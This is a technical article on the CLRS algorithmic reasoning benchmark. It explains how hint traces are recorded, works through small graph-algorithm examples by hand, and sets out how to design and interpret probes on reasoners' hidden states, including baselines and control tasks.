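# Probing neural algorithmic reasoners for intermediate algorithm states on the CLRS benchmark

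## How the CLRS benchmark records an algorithm step by step

Neural algorithmic reasoning is a branch of machine learning that trains neural networks to carry out textbook algorithms, such as those for sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a road network. Such a network is called a neural algorithmic reasoner, or "reasoner" for short. Classical algorithms provably give the right answer on inputs of any size, but someone must first convert the problem into the exact format the algorithm accepts. Neural networks can handle raw, messy inputs, but they are hard to interpret and often fail on inputs larger than those they were trained on. A network that has learned the algorithm itself, rather than just the answers to small examples, should also work on larger inputs.

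Answers alone seldom show whether a network has followed an algorithm's steps, so the field's standard benchmark records those steps too. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) covers 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, whose initials give the benchmark its name. For every input, it provides the correct output and the values of the algorithm's variables at each step. A researcher can stop a trained reasoner after its fifth step and check whether a simple readout recovers, from the network's internal vectors, the values of the algorithm's variables after the algorithm's fifth step.

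When a probe recovers an algorithm's variables from a network's internal vectors, the network may be executing the algorithm, or the vectors may only correlate with the variables because both depend on the same input. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what the benchmark records and how training uses that record.

### Graph neural networks

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them. An edge may carry a number, called its weight, such as the length of a road. Most reasoners are graph neural networks, which keep a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, for each node and update all the hidden states together in rounds. In each round, every node receives a message from each of its neighbours, merges these messages into a single vector, and computes its new hidden state from that vector and its old state. This process is called message passing.

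Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, write the update of node *i* at step *t* as follows:

$$z_i^{(t)} = \left[x_i^{(t)},\, h_i^{(t-1)}\right]$$

$$m_i^{(t)} = \max_{j}\; f_m\!\left(z_i^{(t)}, z_j^{(t)}, e_{ij}^{(t)}, g^{(t)}\right)$$

$$h_i^{(t)} = f_r\!\left(z_i^{(t)}, m_i^{(t)}\right)$$

The vector $x_i$ encodes the current information about node *i*, and $h_i^{(t-1)}$ is the node's hidden state from the previous step. The first line joins the two. The vectors $e_{ij}$ and $g$ encode information about the edge between *i* and *j* and about the whole graph. The message function $f_m$ is a small three-layer neural network, the readout function $f_r$ is a single layer, and the maximum applies separately to each entry of the message vectors. All hidden states start at zero. Because $f_m$ and $f_r$ use the same learned weights for every node and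 step, a network trained on graphs of 16 nodes runs unchanged on graphs of 64.

The resemblance to some classical algorithms is close. The Bellman-Ford algorithm computes the shortest distance from a chosen source node to every other node. It gives the source the distance 0 and all other nodes the distance infinity, and then applies one rule to all nodes again and again until nothing changes:

$$d_i^{(t+1)} = \min\left(d_i^{(t)},\; \min_{j}\left(d_j^{(t)} + w_{ji}\right)\right)$$

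Each node compares its current distance with $d_j + w_{ji}$, the distance it would have if reached through a neighbour *j* along the edge of weight $w_{ji}$. A message-passing network could perform the same computation. Its message function would output $-(d_j + w_{ji})$, the maximum would select the shortest candidate route, and the readout function would reverse the sign and compare the result with the old distance.

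Training isn't guaranteed to find these particular functions, but the match in structure matters in practice. In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019) trained networks on graphs of 20 nodes and tested them on graphs of 100. The network predicted the right predecessor on the shortest path for 88.8% of nodes at the last step when the merging operation was the maximum, compared with 43.9% for the average and 37.3% for the sum.

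### One processor step for each step of the algorithm

A reasoner has an encoder, a message-passing core called the processor, and a decoder. At every step, the encoder turns the problem's inputs and the current values of the algorithm's variables into vectors, which have 128 entries in the networks of Ibarz and colleagues. The processor then performs one round of message passing, and the decoder uses the resulting hidden states to predict the variables' next values. These predictions return to the encoder as inputs for the following step. After the last step, a further decoder produces the final output. The encoder and decoder are mostly linear maps, so nearly all of the computation has to happen in the processor. The processor runs once for each recorded step of the algorithm, so its hidden states at any step can be compared with the algorithm's recorded state at the same step.

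Information can pass from one step to the next through the predicted variables, which the decoder writes out and the encoder reads back in, or directly through the hidden state. Jürß, Jayalath and Veličković (2023) pointed out in *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning* that the hidden state can learn to carry anything that a predicted variable carries. A reasoner may therefore write out a correct record of the algorithm while its next step depends on something other than that record.

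The 2019 networks of Veličković and colleagues had a separate component that estimated, after each step, whether the algorithm had finished. The baseline networks in the CLRS benchmark have no such component. They run for as many steps as the true record contains, even on test inputs, so they are given the length of the algorithm's execution. For some algorithms, that length is informative. The number of rounds of Bellman-Ford, for example, depends on how many edges the shortest paths contain.

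### Hints, traces and the training loss

A trace is the full record of an algorithm's variables on one input. The benchmark calls a single variable at a single step of the trace a hint, because its value serves as extra guidance in training. A hint can belong to a node, an edge or the whole graph, and it has one of five types. A *scalar* is an ordinary number. A *mask* is a yes-or-no value, and a *mask_one* is a yes-or-no value that is yes for exactly one node at a time. A *pointer* identifies another node, and a *categorical* takes one of several fixed classes. Training measures error on scalars by the squared difference between prediction and truth, and error on the other types by a cross-entropy, which penalises the network for giving a low probability to the right value.

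Training minimises the error on the final output plus the average error on the hints. With *K* hints, *T* steps, true values *y* and predictions *ŷ*, the loss has the form

$$L = L_{\text{output}} + \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell_k\!\left(\hat{y}_k^{(t)},\, y_k^{(t)}\right)$$

where $\ell_k$ is the error measure for the type of hint *k*. The output layers that predict the hints, the hint decoders, learn jointly with the processor. As these decoders are largely linear, training pushes the hidden states towards a form from which a linear map can read off the hints. Anyone who later fits a linear readout to such a network and finds the hints there has found, at least in part, what the loss function rewarded. (Some researchers train reasoners on the final output alone, and for those networks a successful readout is more surprising.)

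The benchmark includes hints because different algorithms can produce the same output. Insertion sort and quicksort, for example, return the same sorted list and can be distinguished only by their intermediate steps. Veličković and colleagues describe hints as targets that a network should be able to predict if its reasoning resembles the algorithm. That is plausible, but studies that decode hidden states need the converse, that a network which predicts the hints is executing the algorithm, and this does not follow. Veličković and colleagues also write that networks trained with hints usually fail to reproduce them perfectly and depart from the target algorithm in subtle ways.

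The 2019 experiments in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* show that a network can predict an algorithm's final answer almost perfectly while making many more errors on the intermediate steps. One network merged messages by attention, a learned weighted sum, instead of taking the maximum. On graphs of 100 nodes, its accuracy at determining which nodes the source can reach was 99.97% at the last step but only 92.3% averaged over all steps.

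Whether the network receives true hints during training also affects what its hidden states contain. During a test it has only its own predicted hints, so an early mistake can spoil every later step. Training can instead supply the true hints, a technique called teacher forcing, which keeps later steps from building on the network's mistakes while it is still inaccurate. The original CLRS baselines received the true hints with probability one half at each step, because otherwise errors tended to grow without limit along a run whenever scalar hints were present. Ibarz and colleagues stabilised training in other ways, including a cap on the size of each weight update, and then dropped teacher forcing so that training and testing follow the same procedure. When they restored it, performance fell markedly on the sorting algorithms and on Kruskal's algorithm for spanning trees, but rose on the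 simplest string-matching task.

Ibarz and colleagues also fed the predicted probabilities back to the encoder during training. The earlier baselines had first converted each predicted pointer or mask into a hard decision, as the algorithm itself would. Using probabilities lets the training signal flow back through the predicted hints, but it also means that the hints carry graded confidences, which is more information than the algorithm's own discrete variables hold.

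### What the benchmark contains

Veličković and colleagues narrowed 94 algorithms and data structures from the textbook down to the 30 in CLRS-30. These cover sorting, searching, divide and conquer, greedy methods, dynamic programming, graphs, strings and geometry. They left out problems whose true answers cannot be computed efficiently on large inputs, and algorithms that need to allocate new memory as they run. They also left out tasks with numerical outputs, because scores would depend on how a network represents numbers. So a shortest-path task in CLRS-30 counts as solved when the network predicts the correct predecessor of every node. The distances occur only as hints, which do not count toward the test score.

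The benchmark represents every task as a graph, including tasks that are not about graphs. In sorting, each list element is a node, and in string matching, each character is a node. Each node also has a number between 0 and 1 that marks its position. The algorithms break ties in favour of the node with the smaller number, so that each input has one correct trace.

The benchmark's code calls each recorded variable a "probe", which consists of a stage (input, hint or output), a location (node, edge or graph), a type and values. The fixed set of these for one algorithm is the algorithm's specification. The word "probe" is confusing here because, in research on the inner workings of neural networks, it means a small readout that a researcher fits to the frozen hidden states after training. A study can use this kind of probe to look for the values recorded in a CLRS probe.

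The benchmark's designers left some steps of the textbook pseudocode out of the traces to suit graph neural networks, which process all nodes at once. They tried to make one round of message passing enough to get from the hints at one step to the hints at the next. Their example is insertion sort on the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1. The textbook version moves each new element backwards one place at a time until it fits. The trace records only the state after each insertion, because a network can find the right slot in one round by comparing the element with all the others. A network that matches a CLRS trace is therefore matching a parallelised version of the algorithm that the designers had already adapted to such networks.

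The standard training set for each algorithm has 1,000 traces on inputs of 16 nodes. The validation set has 32 traces on inputs of the same size, and the standard test set has 32 traces on inputs of 64 nodes. The test is out-of-distribution, meaning that its inputs are unlike the training inputs. It is meant to distinguish networks that have learned a general rule from those that have fitted features specific to small graphs. Ibarz and colleagues later trained on freshly generated inputs of mixed sizes up to 16 nodes and varied the density of the graphs, but kept the test size of 64.

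In CLRS-30 every node exchanges messages with every other node, and an extra input marks which pairs are true edges of the problem. The number of messages grows with the square of the number of nodes, which makes tests on very large graphs impractical. *SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) introduced a sparse variant in which messages travel only along the problem's own edges. It has six algorithms: breadth-first search, depth-first search, Dijkstra's algorithm, Prim's algorithm (here for the *maximum* spanning tree) and two from distributed computing. Its training graphs have at most 16 nodes and its test graphs up to 1,600, from three families of random graphs. Its baseline networks use predicted hints, if at all, only to compute the loss and never feed them back, so only the hidden state carries the computation forward.

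On the larger graphs, the usual per-node accuracy score can be high even when almost no graph is solved completely. A SALSA-CLRS baseline trained without hints was tested on breadth-first search in random graphs of 1,600 nodes from the same family as the training graphs. It found the right parent for 99.1% of nodes but got every parent right in only 0.3% of graphs, since 99.1% accuracy still leaves about 14 wrong parents in a graph of that size. On graphs that triangulate random points in the plane, where the search must go much deeper, per-node accuracy also fell, to about 66%.

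### The hints for three graph algorithms

Breadth-first search, Bellman-Ford and Prim's algorithm recur throughout the research on decoding. Breadth-first search starts at a source node and spreads outwards, one edge further at each step, until it has found every node that the source can reach. Prim's algorithm builds a minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest set of edges that connects all nodes. It begins with a single node and repeatedly adds the outside node whose connection to the tree is lightest. These are the variables that CLRS records for them:

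| Algorithm | Hint | Name in CLRS | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | whether the search has reached the node | reach_h | mask |
| | the node's parent in the search tree | pi_h | pointer |
| Bellman-Ford | current shortest distance from the source | d | scalar |
| | parent on the current shortest path | pi_h | pointer |
| | whether the node has a finite distance yet | msk | mask |
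| Prim | key: lightest known edge from the tree to the node | key | scalar |
| | parent in the spanning tree | pi_h | pointer |
| | whether the node already belongs to the tree | mark | mask |
| | whether the node is waiting in the queue | in_queue | mask |
| | the node now in hand | u | mask_one |

*Are Large-Language Models Graph Algorithmic Reasoners?* (2024), which converts CLRS traces into text for language models, lists the same names for breadth-first search and Prim. For Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, it lists the same bookkeeping variables as for Prim, except that a distance replaces the key. The mask in Bellman-Ford is a separate yes-or-no value that records whether a node has a distance yet, because a network cannot sensibly learn to output infinity as a number. The 2019 experiments instead replaced infinity with a number slightly above the length of the longest shortest path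 in the graph.

For breadth-first search, *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) defines a node's value in the reached set at step *t* as 1 if the source can reach the node over at most *t* edges, and 0 otherwise. Bellman-Ford's distance at step *t* can similarly be read as the length of the shortest route that uses at most *t* edges. Ibarz and colleagues note that breadth-first search is Bellman-Ford on a graph where all edges have the same weight.

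Both of these algorithms treat all nodes in parallel. At each step every node applies the same rule to its neighbours' values, as in a round of message passing. Prim's algorithm is sequential. At each step it selects one node, adds it to the tree and revises the keys of that node's neighbours, leaving the rest of the graph unchanged. A reasoner still updates every hidden state at every step, so to follow Prim's algorithm it has to learn to leave most of them effectively unchanged. It also has to find the smallest key in the entire queue at each step. One round is enough for that in CLRS-30, where all nodes exchange messages, but generally not in a sparse graph, where the keys of two distant nodes cannot be compared within a single round. A SALSA-CLRS baseline still found the right parent for 92.8% of nodes in the spanning-tree task on graphs of 16 nodes, although with one round per step it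 cannot in general have been selecting nodes as Prim's algorithm does.

### Four nodes, worked by hand

A small example makes the differences concrete. Take an undirected graph with the nodes s, a, b and c, where s is the source, and four edges: s–a with weight 1, s–b with weight 4, a–b with weight 2 and b–c with weight 3. The two parallel algorithms produce these records:

| Round | Reached by breadth-first search | Its parents | Bellman-Ford distances of a, b, c | Its parents |
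|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | s | – | ∞, ∞, ∞ | – |
| 1 | s, a, b | a: s; b: s | 1, 4, ∞ | a: s; b: s |
| 2 | s, a, b, c | a: s; b: s; c: b | 1, 3, 7 | a: s; b: a; c: b |
| 3 | no change | no change | 1, 3, 6 | no change |

In round 2, the detour through a lowers node b's distance from 4 to 3. In the same round, c computes its first distance using b's value from the end of round 1, which was 4, so c receives 4 + 3 = 7. One round later, c corrects this to 3 + 3 = 6. Although 7 is not the shortest distance to c, it correctly records what Bellman-Ford computes in round 2. A network that found shortest paths more directly would not need to represent the 7. The parents are final after round 2, so they don't show that the distances are still changing.

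Like Prim's algorithm, Dijkstra's algorithm starts at s and handles one node at a time. Dijkstra's always takes the waiting node with the smallest distance from the source.

| Node taken | Prim's keys for a, b, c | Dijkstra's distances for a, b, c | Parents in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 1, 4, ∞ | 1, 4, ∞ | a: s; b: s |
| a | 1, 2, ∞ | 1, 3, ∞ | a: s; b: a |
| b | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 6 | a: s; b: a; c: b |
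| c | no change | no change | no change |

The records of Prim's and Dijkstra's algorithms differ only in the nodes' stored values. Both algorithms take the nodes in the same order, hold the same nodes in the queue at each step, and assign the same parents. The pseudocode in *How to transfer algorithmic reasoning knowledge to learn new algorithms?* (2021) shows why the values differ. When Prim takes node *u*, the candidate value for each neighbour is the weight of the connecting edge, while Dijkstra adds *u*'s stored value to that weight. The final stored values are 1, 2, 3 for Prim and 1, 3, 6 for Dijkstra.

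Decoding the parents, marks, queue and current node without error on this graph would not show whether the network is running Prim or Dijkstra. The final output would not show this either, because both tasks in CLRS-30 output the set of parents. Only Prim's key and Dijkstra's distance differ, and their final values correlate at 0.99 across the three nodes. A linear readout from a network that stored Dijkstra's distances would therefore account for almost 99% of the variance in Prim's keys. Three points prove little about real networks, but larger graphs can have the same problem wherever nodes far from the source also tend to connect through high-weight edges.

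With a fifth edge, s–c, of weight 5, the two algorithms produce different trees. Dijkstra keeps s as the parent of c, because 5 is less than the distance of 6 through a and b. Prim changes the parent of c to b when it takes b, because the edge b–c weighs only 3. Both algorithms still take the nodes in the order s, a, b, c, so the marks, the queue and the current node still don't distinguish them. If s–c weighs 2.5 instead, the trees are the same but the order differs. After a, Dijkstra takes c (distance 2.5 against 3 for b), whereas Prim takes b (key 2 against 2.5 for c).

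Some recorded variables cannot distinguish two algorithms, and which ones depends on the input. The benchmark's random graphs have many edges, so their shortest-path trees and minimum spanning trees usually differ somewhere, and the two tasks are far from interchangeable. But an average over all nodes and steps mixes the few places where the algorithms differ with the many where they agree. A high score for decoding Prim's parents is evidence that the model follows Prim's algorithm only to the extent that the score stays high where Dijkstra's algorithm, or any other plausible alternative, would give a different value.

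### How well reasoners perform in 2026

CLRS-30 uses F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the network finds. For pointers, where every node gets exactly one answer, the benchmark's F1 equals the percentage of correct answers. The best 2022 baseline averaged 52% on the 64-node tests, although the strongest type of network had scored above 90% on nearly every task with inputs of the training size. Scores varied widely between algorithms. A baseline that merged messages by taking their maximum scored 99.9% on breadth-first search, 92.0% on Bellman-Ford and 69.1% on Prim, but only 6.5% on depth-first search.

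Since then the average has risen by more than 35 percentage points. In *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) report 88.4%, against 83.6% for the improved processor that Ibarz and colleagues introduced in 2022. Their method blanks out some of the hints and trains the encoder to reconstruct them from the rest. The 88.4% is somewhat optimistic because it uses the best of five blanking rates for each group of tasks, but the method still reached 87.1% with no blanking. It raised accuracy on depth-first search from around 60% to nearly 100%, and accuracy on graph algorithms as a group is now 94.7%.

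Performance is weak on searching, at 61.2%, and on string matching, at 74.7%, where results vary widely between training runs. The searching group consists of finding a minimum, binary search and quickselect. Quickselect recursively finds the element of a given rank, and every 2022 baseline scored below 5% on it.

Floyd-Warshall, which computes shortest paths between all pairs of nodes, was also long considered one of the hardest tasks. *Improving the Compositionality of Triplet-Based Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, a 2026 conference paper, attributes the earlier failure to the standard encoder and decoder, which passed edge pointers through too narrow a representation. Letting more information through at that point raised accuracy from 46% to 95% on Floyd-Warshall and from 91% to 98% on the task of ordering matrix multiplications. This matters to anyone who decodes hidden states, because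 when a reasoner's own hint decoder gets a variable wrong, the fault may lie in the decoder, and the processor may have been capable of the computation.

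## How to decode a hidden state, and what a score must beat

A probe can show whether the hidden states contain a variable that the reasoner's own hint decoder predicts incorrectly. Interpreting the probe's score is harder than fitting the probe, because a probe can score well on labels that hardly vary or that can be predicted from the problem's inputs alone.

### The procedure

For one trained reasoner and one variable of the trace, the procedure is as follows:

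1. Freeze the reasoner's weights and run it on new graphs, letting it feed back its own predicted hints as in an ordinary test.
2. After each step *t*, store the hidden state $h_i^{(t)}$ of every node *i*, together with the true value $y_i^{(t)}$ from the trace.
3. Assign whole graphs to a training set, a validation set and a test set.
4. Fit one probe to the training set for all steps together, and use the validation set to choose the strength of the penalty on large weights.
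5. Report the test score separately for each step and each graph size, including sizes larger than any in the probe's training set.
6. Repeat the procedure for each baseline.

The split has to be by graph because the states within a graph are far from independent. Nodes exchange messages, and once the algorithm has finished with a node, its label stays fixed and its state may hardly change. A random split of nodes and steps would put near-copies in both the training and test sets. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which probes language models, likewise splits its data by question because the states within one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated.

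A single probe for all steps is a stricter test than a separate probe for each step. The processor applies the same weights at every step, so a variable it uses throughout the run should keep much the same format. Separate probes could pick up a different regularity at each step.

The losses are of the same kinds as in the reasoner's training. For a yes-or-no variable, such as whether breadth-first search has reached node *i*, the probe has a weight vector *w* and an offset *b*, and the loss is the binary cross-entropy:

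$$p_i^{(t)} = \sigma\!\left(w^\top h_i^{(t)} + b\right), \qquad \ell = -\,y_i^{(t)}\log p_i^{(t)} - \left(1-y_i^{(t)}\right)\log\left(1-p_i^{(t)}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For a pointer, such as a node's parent, the probe needs the states of two nodes at a time. A matrix *A* gives every pair of nodes a score, and the loss is low when the true parent $y_i^{(t)}$ receives a high probability:

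$$P_i^{(t)}(j) = \frac{\exp\!\left(h_i^{(t)\top} A\, h_j^{(t)}\right)}{\sum_k \exp\!\left(h_i^{(t)\top} A\, h_k^{(t)}\right)}, \qquad \ell = -\log P_i^{(t)}\!\left(y_i^{(t)}\right)$$

This is a bilinear probe, meaning that it is linear in each of the two states. For a number, such as Bellman-Ford's distance, the probe is linear and the loss is the squared error, taken only over nodes that already have a finite distance:

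$$\hat d_i^{(t)} = w^\top h_i^{(t)} + b, \qquad \ell = \left(\hat d_i^{(t)} - d_i^{(t)}\right)^2$$

The usual score for numbers is $R^2$, the share of the variance that the probe explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than predicting the average every time. With hidden states of 128 entries, the probe for a mask or a number has 129 parameters, while the pointer probe has 16,384, which gives it much more room to memorise.

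### What training on hints already guarantees

*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (2023) notes that a hint decoder is mainly a linear layer, so a new linear probe can have the same form. If both read the same hidden state, the probe could use the decoder's weights, so the best linear probe without a regularization penalty can do no worse than the decoder on the data used to fit the probe. If a reasoner already predicts its hints well, decoding them again with a probe adds little.

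Probing is more informative for variables that were not among the hints, and for cases where the fresh probe succeeds but the hint decoder fails.

The timing of the labels also matters, because the state after step *t* can contain both the hints for step *t* − 1, which were an input, and those for step *t*, which the network had to work out. Decoding the older hints may show only that a copy of the input survived one round of message passing. Huang and colleagues also train their encoder to reconstruct the current hints, so in their networks this kind of decoding recovers information that the network was explicitly trained to keep.

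### Baselines

Each baseline corresponds to an explanation of a high score that doesn't involve the network executing the algorithm:

| Baseline | How it works | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | Give the most frequent answer for each step | The labels hardly vary |
| Inputs alone | Fit the probe to the problem's inputs, without a network | The inputs already give the variable away |
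| Untrained baseline | Fit the probe to the same architecture with random weights | The architecture produces the pattern without training |
| Control task | Fit the probe to the real states with random labels | The probe memorises |
| Shifted labels | Fit the probe to labels from earlier or later steps | The states hold an old value or the final answer |
| Change-only scoring | Score only nodes whose label changes at that step | The score comes from labels that stay the same |

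Breadth-first search on dense graphs shows why the simplest two are necessary. Veličković and colleagues report that most graph inputs in CLRS-30 are Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which each pair of nodes has an edge with some fixed probability. Suppose that this probability is one half and the graph has 16 nodes. After one step, the search has reached the source's neighbours, which are about half of the other nodes and can be read directly from the input. A node remains unreached after two steps only if it has no edge to the source and shares no neighbour with it, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.75¹⁴, or about 0.9%. From the second step on, the constant answer "reached" is therefore right for about 99% of nodes. On 64 nodes, fewer than one node in ten million is still unreached after two steps.

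An input-only baseline has to include information about the graph's edges. In breadth-first search, a node's own inputs are little more than its position and whether it is the source, so a probe given only those would be too easy to beat. A fairer baseline would also receive the node's number of neighbours and whether it has an edge to the source.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) reports a comparison of this kind on a graph network that builds molecules step by step. It compares linear probes for eleven chemical properties fitted to the network's states with the same probes fitted to standard chemical descriptors, computed without the network. The network's states never beat the descriptors by more than 0.036, and they did worse on four properties. When the test set contained only molecules whose core structure was absent from the training set,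 the descriptors' score for drug-likeness fell from 0.612 to 0.568 while the network's barely changed, so the network scored higher. The choice of data split can therefore change whether a network beats the baseline, by changing the baseline's score.

### Labels that stay the same

In the four-node example, breadth-first search reaches nodes a and b in round 1 and node c in round 2. Rounds 1 to 3 contain 12 labels, of which 11 are "reached". A probe that ignored the hidden states and always predicted "reached" would score 92%. Copying each label from the previous round would score 75%, since three of the 12 labels change.

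For Prim's algorithm, the problem grows with the size of the graph. Each step adds one node to the tree, so copying the previous step's marks is correct for every node but one. That gives an accuracy of 93.8% on graphs of 16 nodes and 98.4% on graphs of 64. A probe could miss the newly added node at every step and still appear to generalise well to larger graphs.

Scoring only the labels that have just changed removes this advantage, but it creates a problem for variables that change in only one direction. Every change in the reached set is from "no" to "yes", so always answering "reached" gets all of them right. The remedy is to also score the nodes that the search will reach at the next step and average the accuracies of the two groups, so that always answering "reached" scores 50%.

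Scoring only the changes also doesn't fully expose a network that holds the final answer from the start. In the same example, Bellman-Ford changes a parent four times, and a network that held the final parents throughout would be right on three of those changes. It would be wrong only about node b, whose parent is s in round 1 and a from round 2 on.

Researchers can test for this with shifted labels, by fitting the same probe to the labels from *k* steps earlier or later and plotting the score against *k*. If the network keeps pace with the algorithm, the score should peak at *k* = 0. If the states after round 1 predict the final parents better than the current parents, the network is using a different procedure. When most labels stay the same from one step to the next, the curve flattens, so the comparison works best on nodes whose labels differ between the steps being compared.

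### Random weights and the distance from the source

In breadth-first search, the algorithm and the network's messages can spread from the source at the same speed. If messages pass only along the graph's edges, then after *t* steps every node more than *t* hops from node s has the same state whether or not s is marked as the source. This holds for any fixed network weights.

The proof is by induction on *t*. All hidden states start at zero, so the claim holds at *t* = 0. For *t* ≥ 1, take a node *i* more than *t* hops from s. Its new state depends on the inputs and previous states of *i* and its neighbours. These nodes are all more than *t* − 1 hops from s, so by the induction hypothesis their previous states are the same in both runs. None of them is s, so their inputs are the same too. Node *i* therefore computes the same state in both runs.

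After *t* steps, breadth-first search has reached exactly the nodes within *t* hops of the source. The source mark therefore cannot have influenced any unreached node in a network of this kind, even if the weights are random.

This doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can find the boundary, because the probe is given only one of the two runs. It can in a simple case, where the source mark is the only non-zero input, the layers have no constant offsets, and the activation function never gives negative values. The states of unreached nodes then stay at exactly zero, while those of reached nodes nearly always have some positive entries. Summing the entries, which is a linear operation, separates the two groups perfectly without any training. Real reasoners also receive node positions and have offsets, so the states of unreached nodes vary as well. The untrained score could then be anywhere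 between chance and perfect, so it has to be measured.

The derivation doesn't apply to most CLRS-30 networks, because they are fully connected and every node receives information from the source in the first round. Among the baselines of Veličković and colleagues, the exception is the pointer graph network, which sends messages only along the edges and pointers given by the inputs and hints, though a wrongly predicted pointer can still link two distant nodes. The derivation also holds for the sparse networks of SALSA-CLRS, which never feed predicted hints back. In other networks, a vector for the whole graph, or a predicted pointer returned as an input, could carry information about the source further than *t* hops.

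Fully connected networks still need an untrained baseline, because the true edges are among their inputs. After one round, a node's state in an untrained network therefore depends on whether the node is a neighbour of the source, which is all the information in the reached set at step 1.

The untrained network must also receive the same kind of feedback as the trained one. If it received the true hints from the previous step, its inputs would include the old reached set, and that alone would make the baseline high.

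### How much random networks give away

Probes on untrained networks often score nearly as well as probes on trained ones. A S and colleagues gave their molecule-building network random weights and repeated their probes on the same 32,054 molecules. The probe scores for the untrained network were within 0.036 of those for the trained one on every property. On drug-likeness, the untrained network scored 0.581 and the trained one 0.586. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so training had clearly changed it, but these probes could not detect the difference.

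One random network is a thin basis for comparison, because scores vary between random initialisations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent emotional responses in a dead fish, recommends a statistical test. The researcher fits probes to *B* networks with fresh random weights and counts how many score at least as well as the trained network:

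$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\,b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\,\}}{B+1}$$

With 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. The paper applied the test to BERT, a language model, using 100 random copies. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers.

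The baseline also needs as much tuning as the trained network. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) decoded the positions of figures in drawings from a vision model. The trained model reached an $R^2$ of 0.88. A copy with random weights reached 0.33 when they fixed the penalty on the probe's weights in advance, and 0.66 when they chose it by cross-validation. More than half of the apparent effect of training, measured against the untuned baseline, was therefore due to the penalty.

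### Control tasks and nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe can find variables that a linear one misses, but it can also do some of the computation itself. Suppose a reasoner stores distances and edge weights but never computes parents. A sufficiently flexible probe with access to those distances and weights could pick the neighbour with the smallest sum of the two, which is the Bellman-Ford step that the researcher was looking for in the reasoner.

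Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, a language model, for each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

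| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Grammatical parent, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical parent, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

Finding a word's grammatical parent has the same form as predicting a CLRS pointer. In the control task, each word followed an arbitrary rule and always pointed to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The nonlinear probe learned these rules slightly better than it learned the grammar, so its lead over the bilinear probe on the real task is weak evidence that the model stores the grammar in nonlinear form. Reducing the hidden layer of the part-of-speech probe from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular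 way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

A control task for CLRS must tie its labels to something that recurs from graph to graph, as words recur from sentence to sentence. If every node got an independent random label, any probe would score at chance on new graphs, however much it could memorise. The labels could instead be tied to the node's position number. Each position would get a random label, or a rule such as "point to the first node", and keep it in all graphs of the same size.

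*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a different control that suits step-by-step records. It trained networks on sequence tasks, such as tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd, then swapped whole series of labels between sequences. This keeps each series realistic but breaks its link with the input. The control probes stayed within 0.003 of the accuracy available from position in the sequence alone, while the real probes scored above 0.93. For a reasoner, the equivalent would pair the hidden states from one graph with the trace of another graph of the same size. This exposes scores that come from typical timing, such as most nodes being reached by the third step.

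Other researchers dispute what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but always has the same tag in the control task. It objects that the control therefore rewards pure memorisation and hardly resembles the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probe read a random network instead of a trained one, so control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still presents selectivity as the answer to overly powerful probes.

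Selectivity and the untrained baseline can also support different conclusions. With linear probes for part of speech, ELMo's second layer scored 96.6% and an untrained network 96.3%, which suggests that training contributed almost nothing. But selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words. Likewise, a probe on an untrained reasoner may match the trained score by using different information to predict the same labels. If the scores tie, the trained score is not evidence of learning, but the network may still have learned something.

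### What a linear probe's success or failure proves

Work from 2026 has weakened the case for treating linear decoding as proof of how a network organises information. Kutluozen and colleagues restate a known mathematical result that, given enough random features, a linear readout can recover almost any smooth function of the input. In their simulation, recovering two numbers from the states of a random network already gave an $R^2$ close to 1 at a width of about 100, which is less than the 128 entries of a typical CLRS hidden state. Two numbers are much easier to recover than the trace of an algorithm on a graph, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it shows that random features can suffice at quite small widths.

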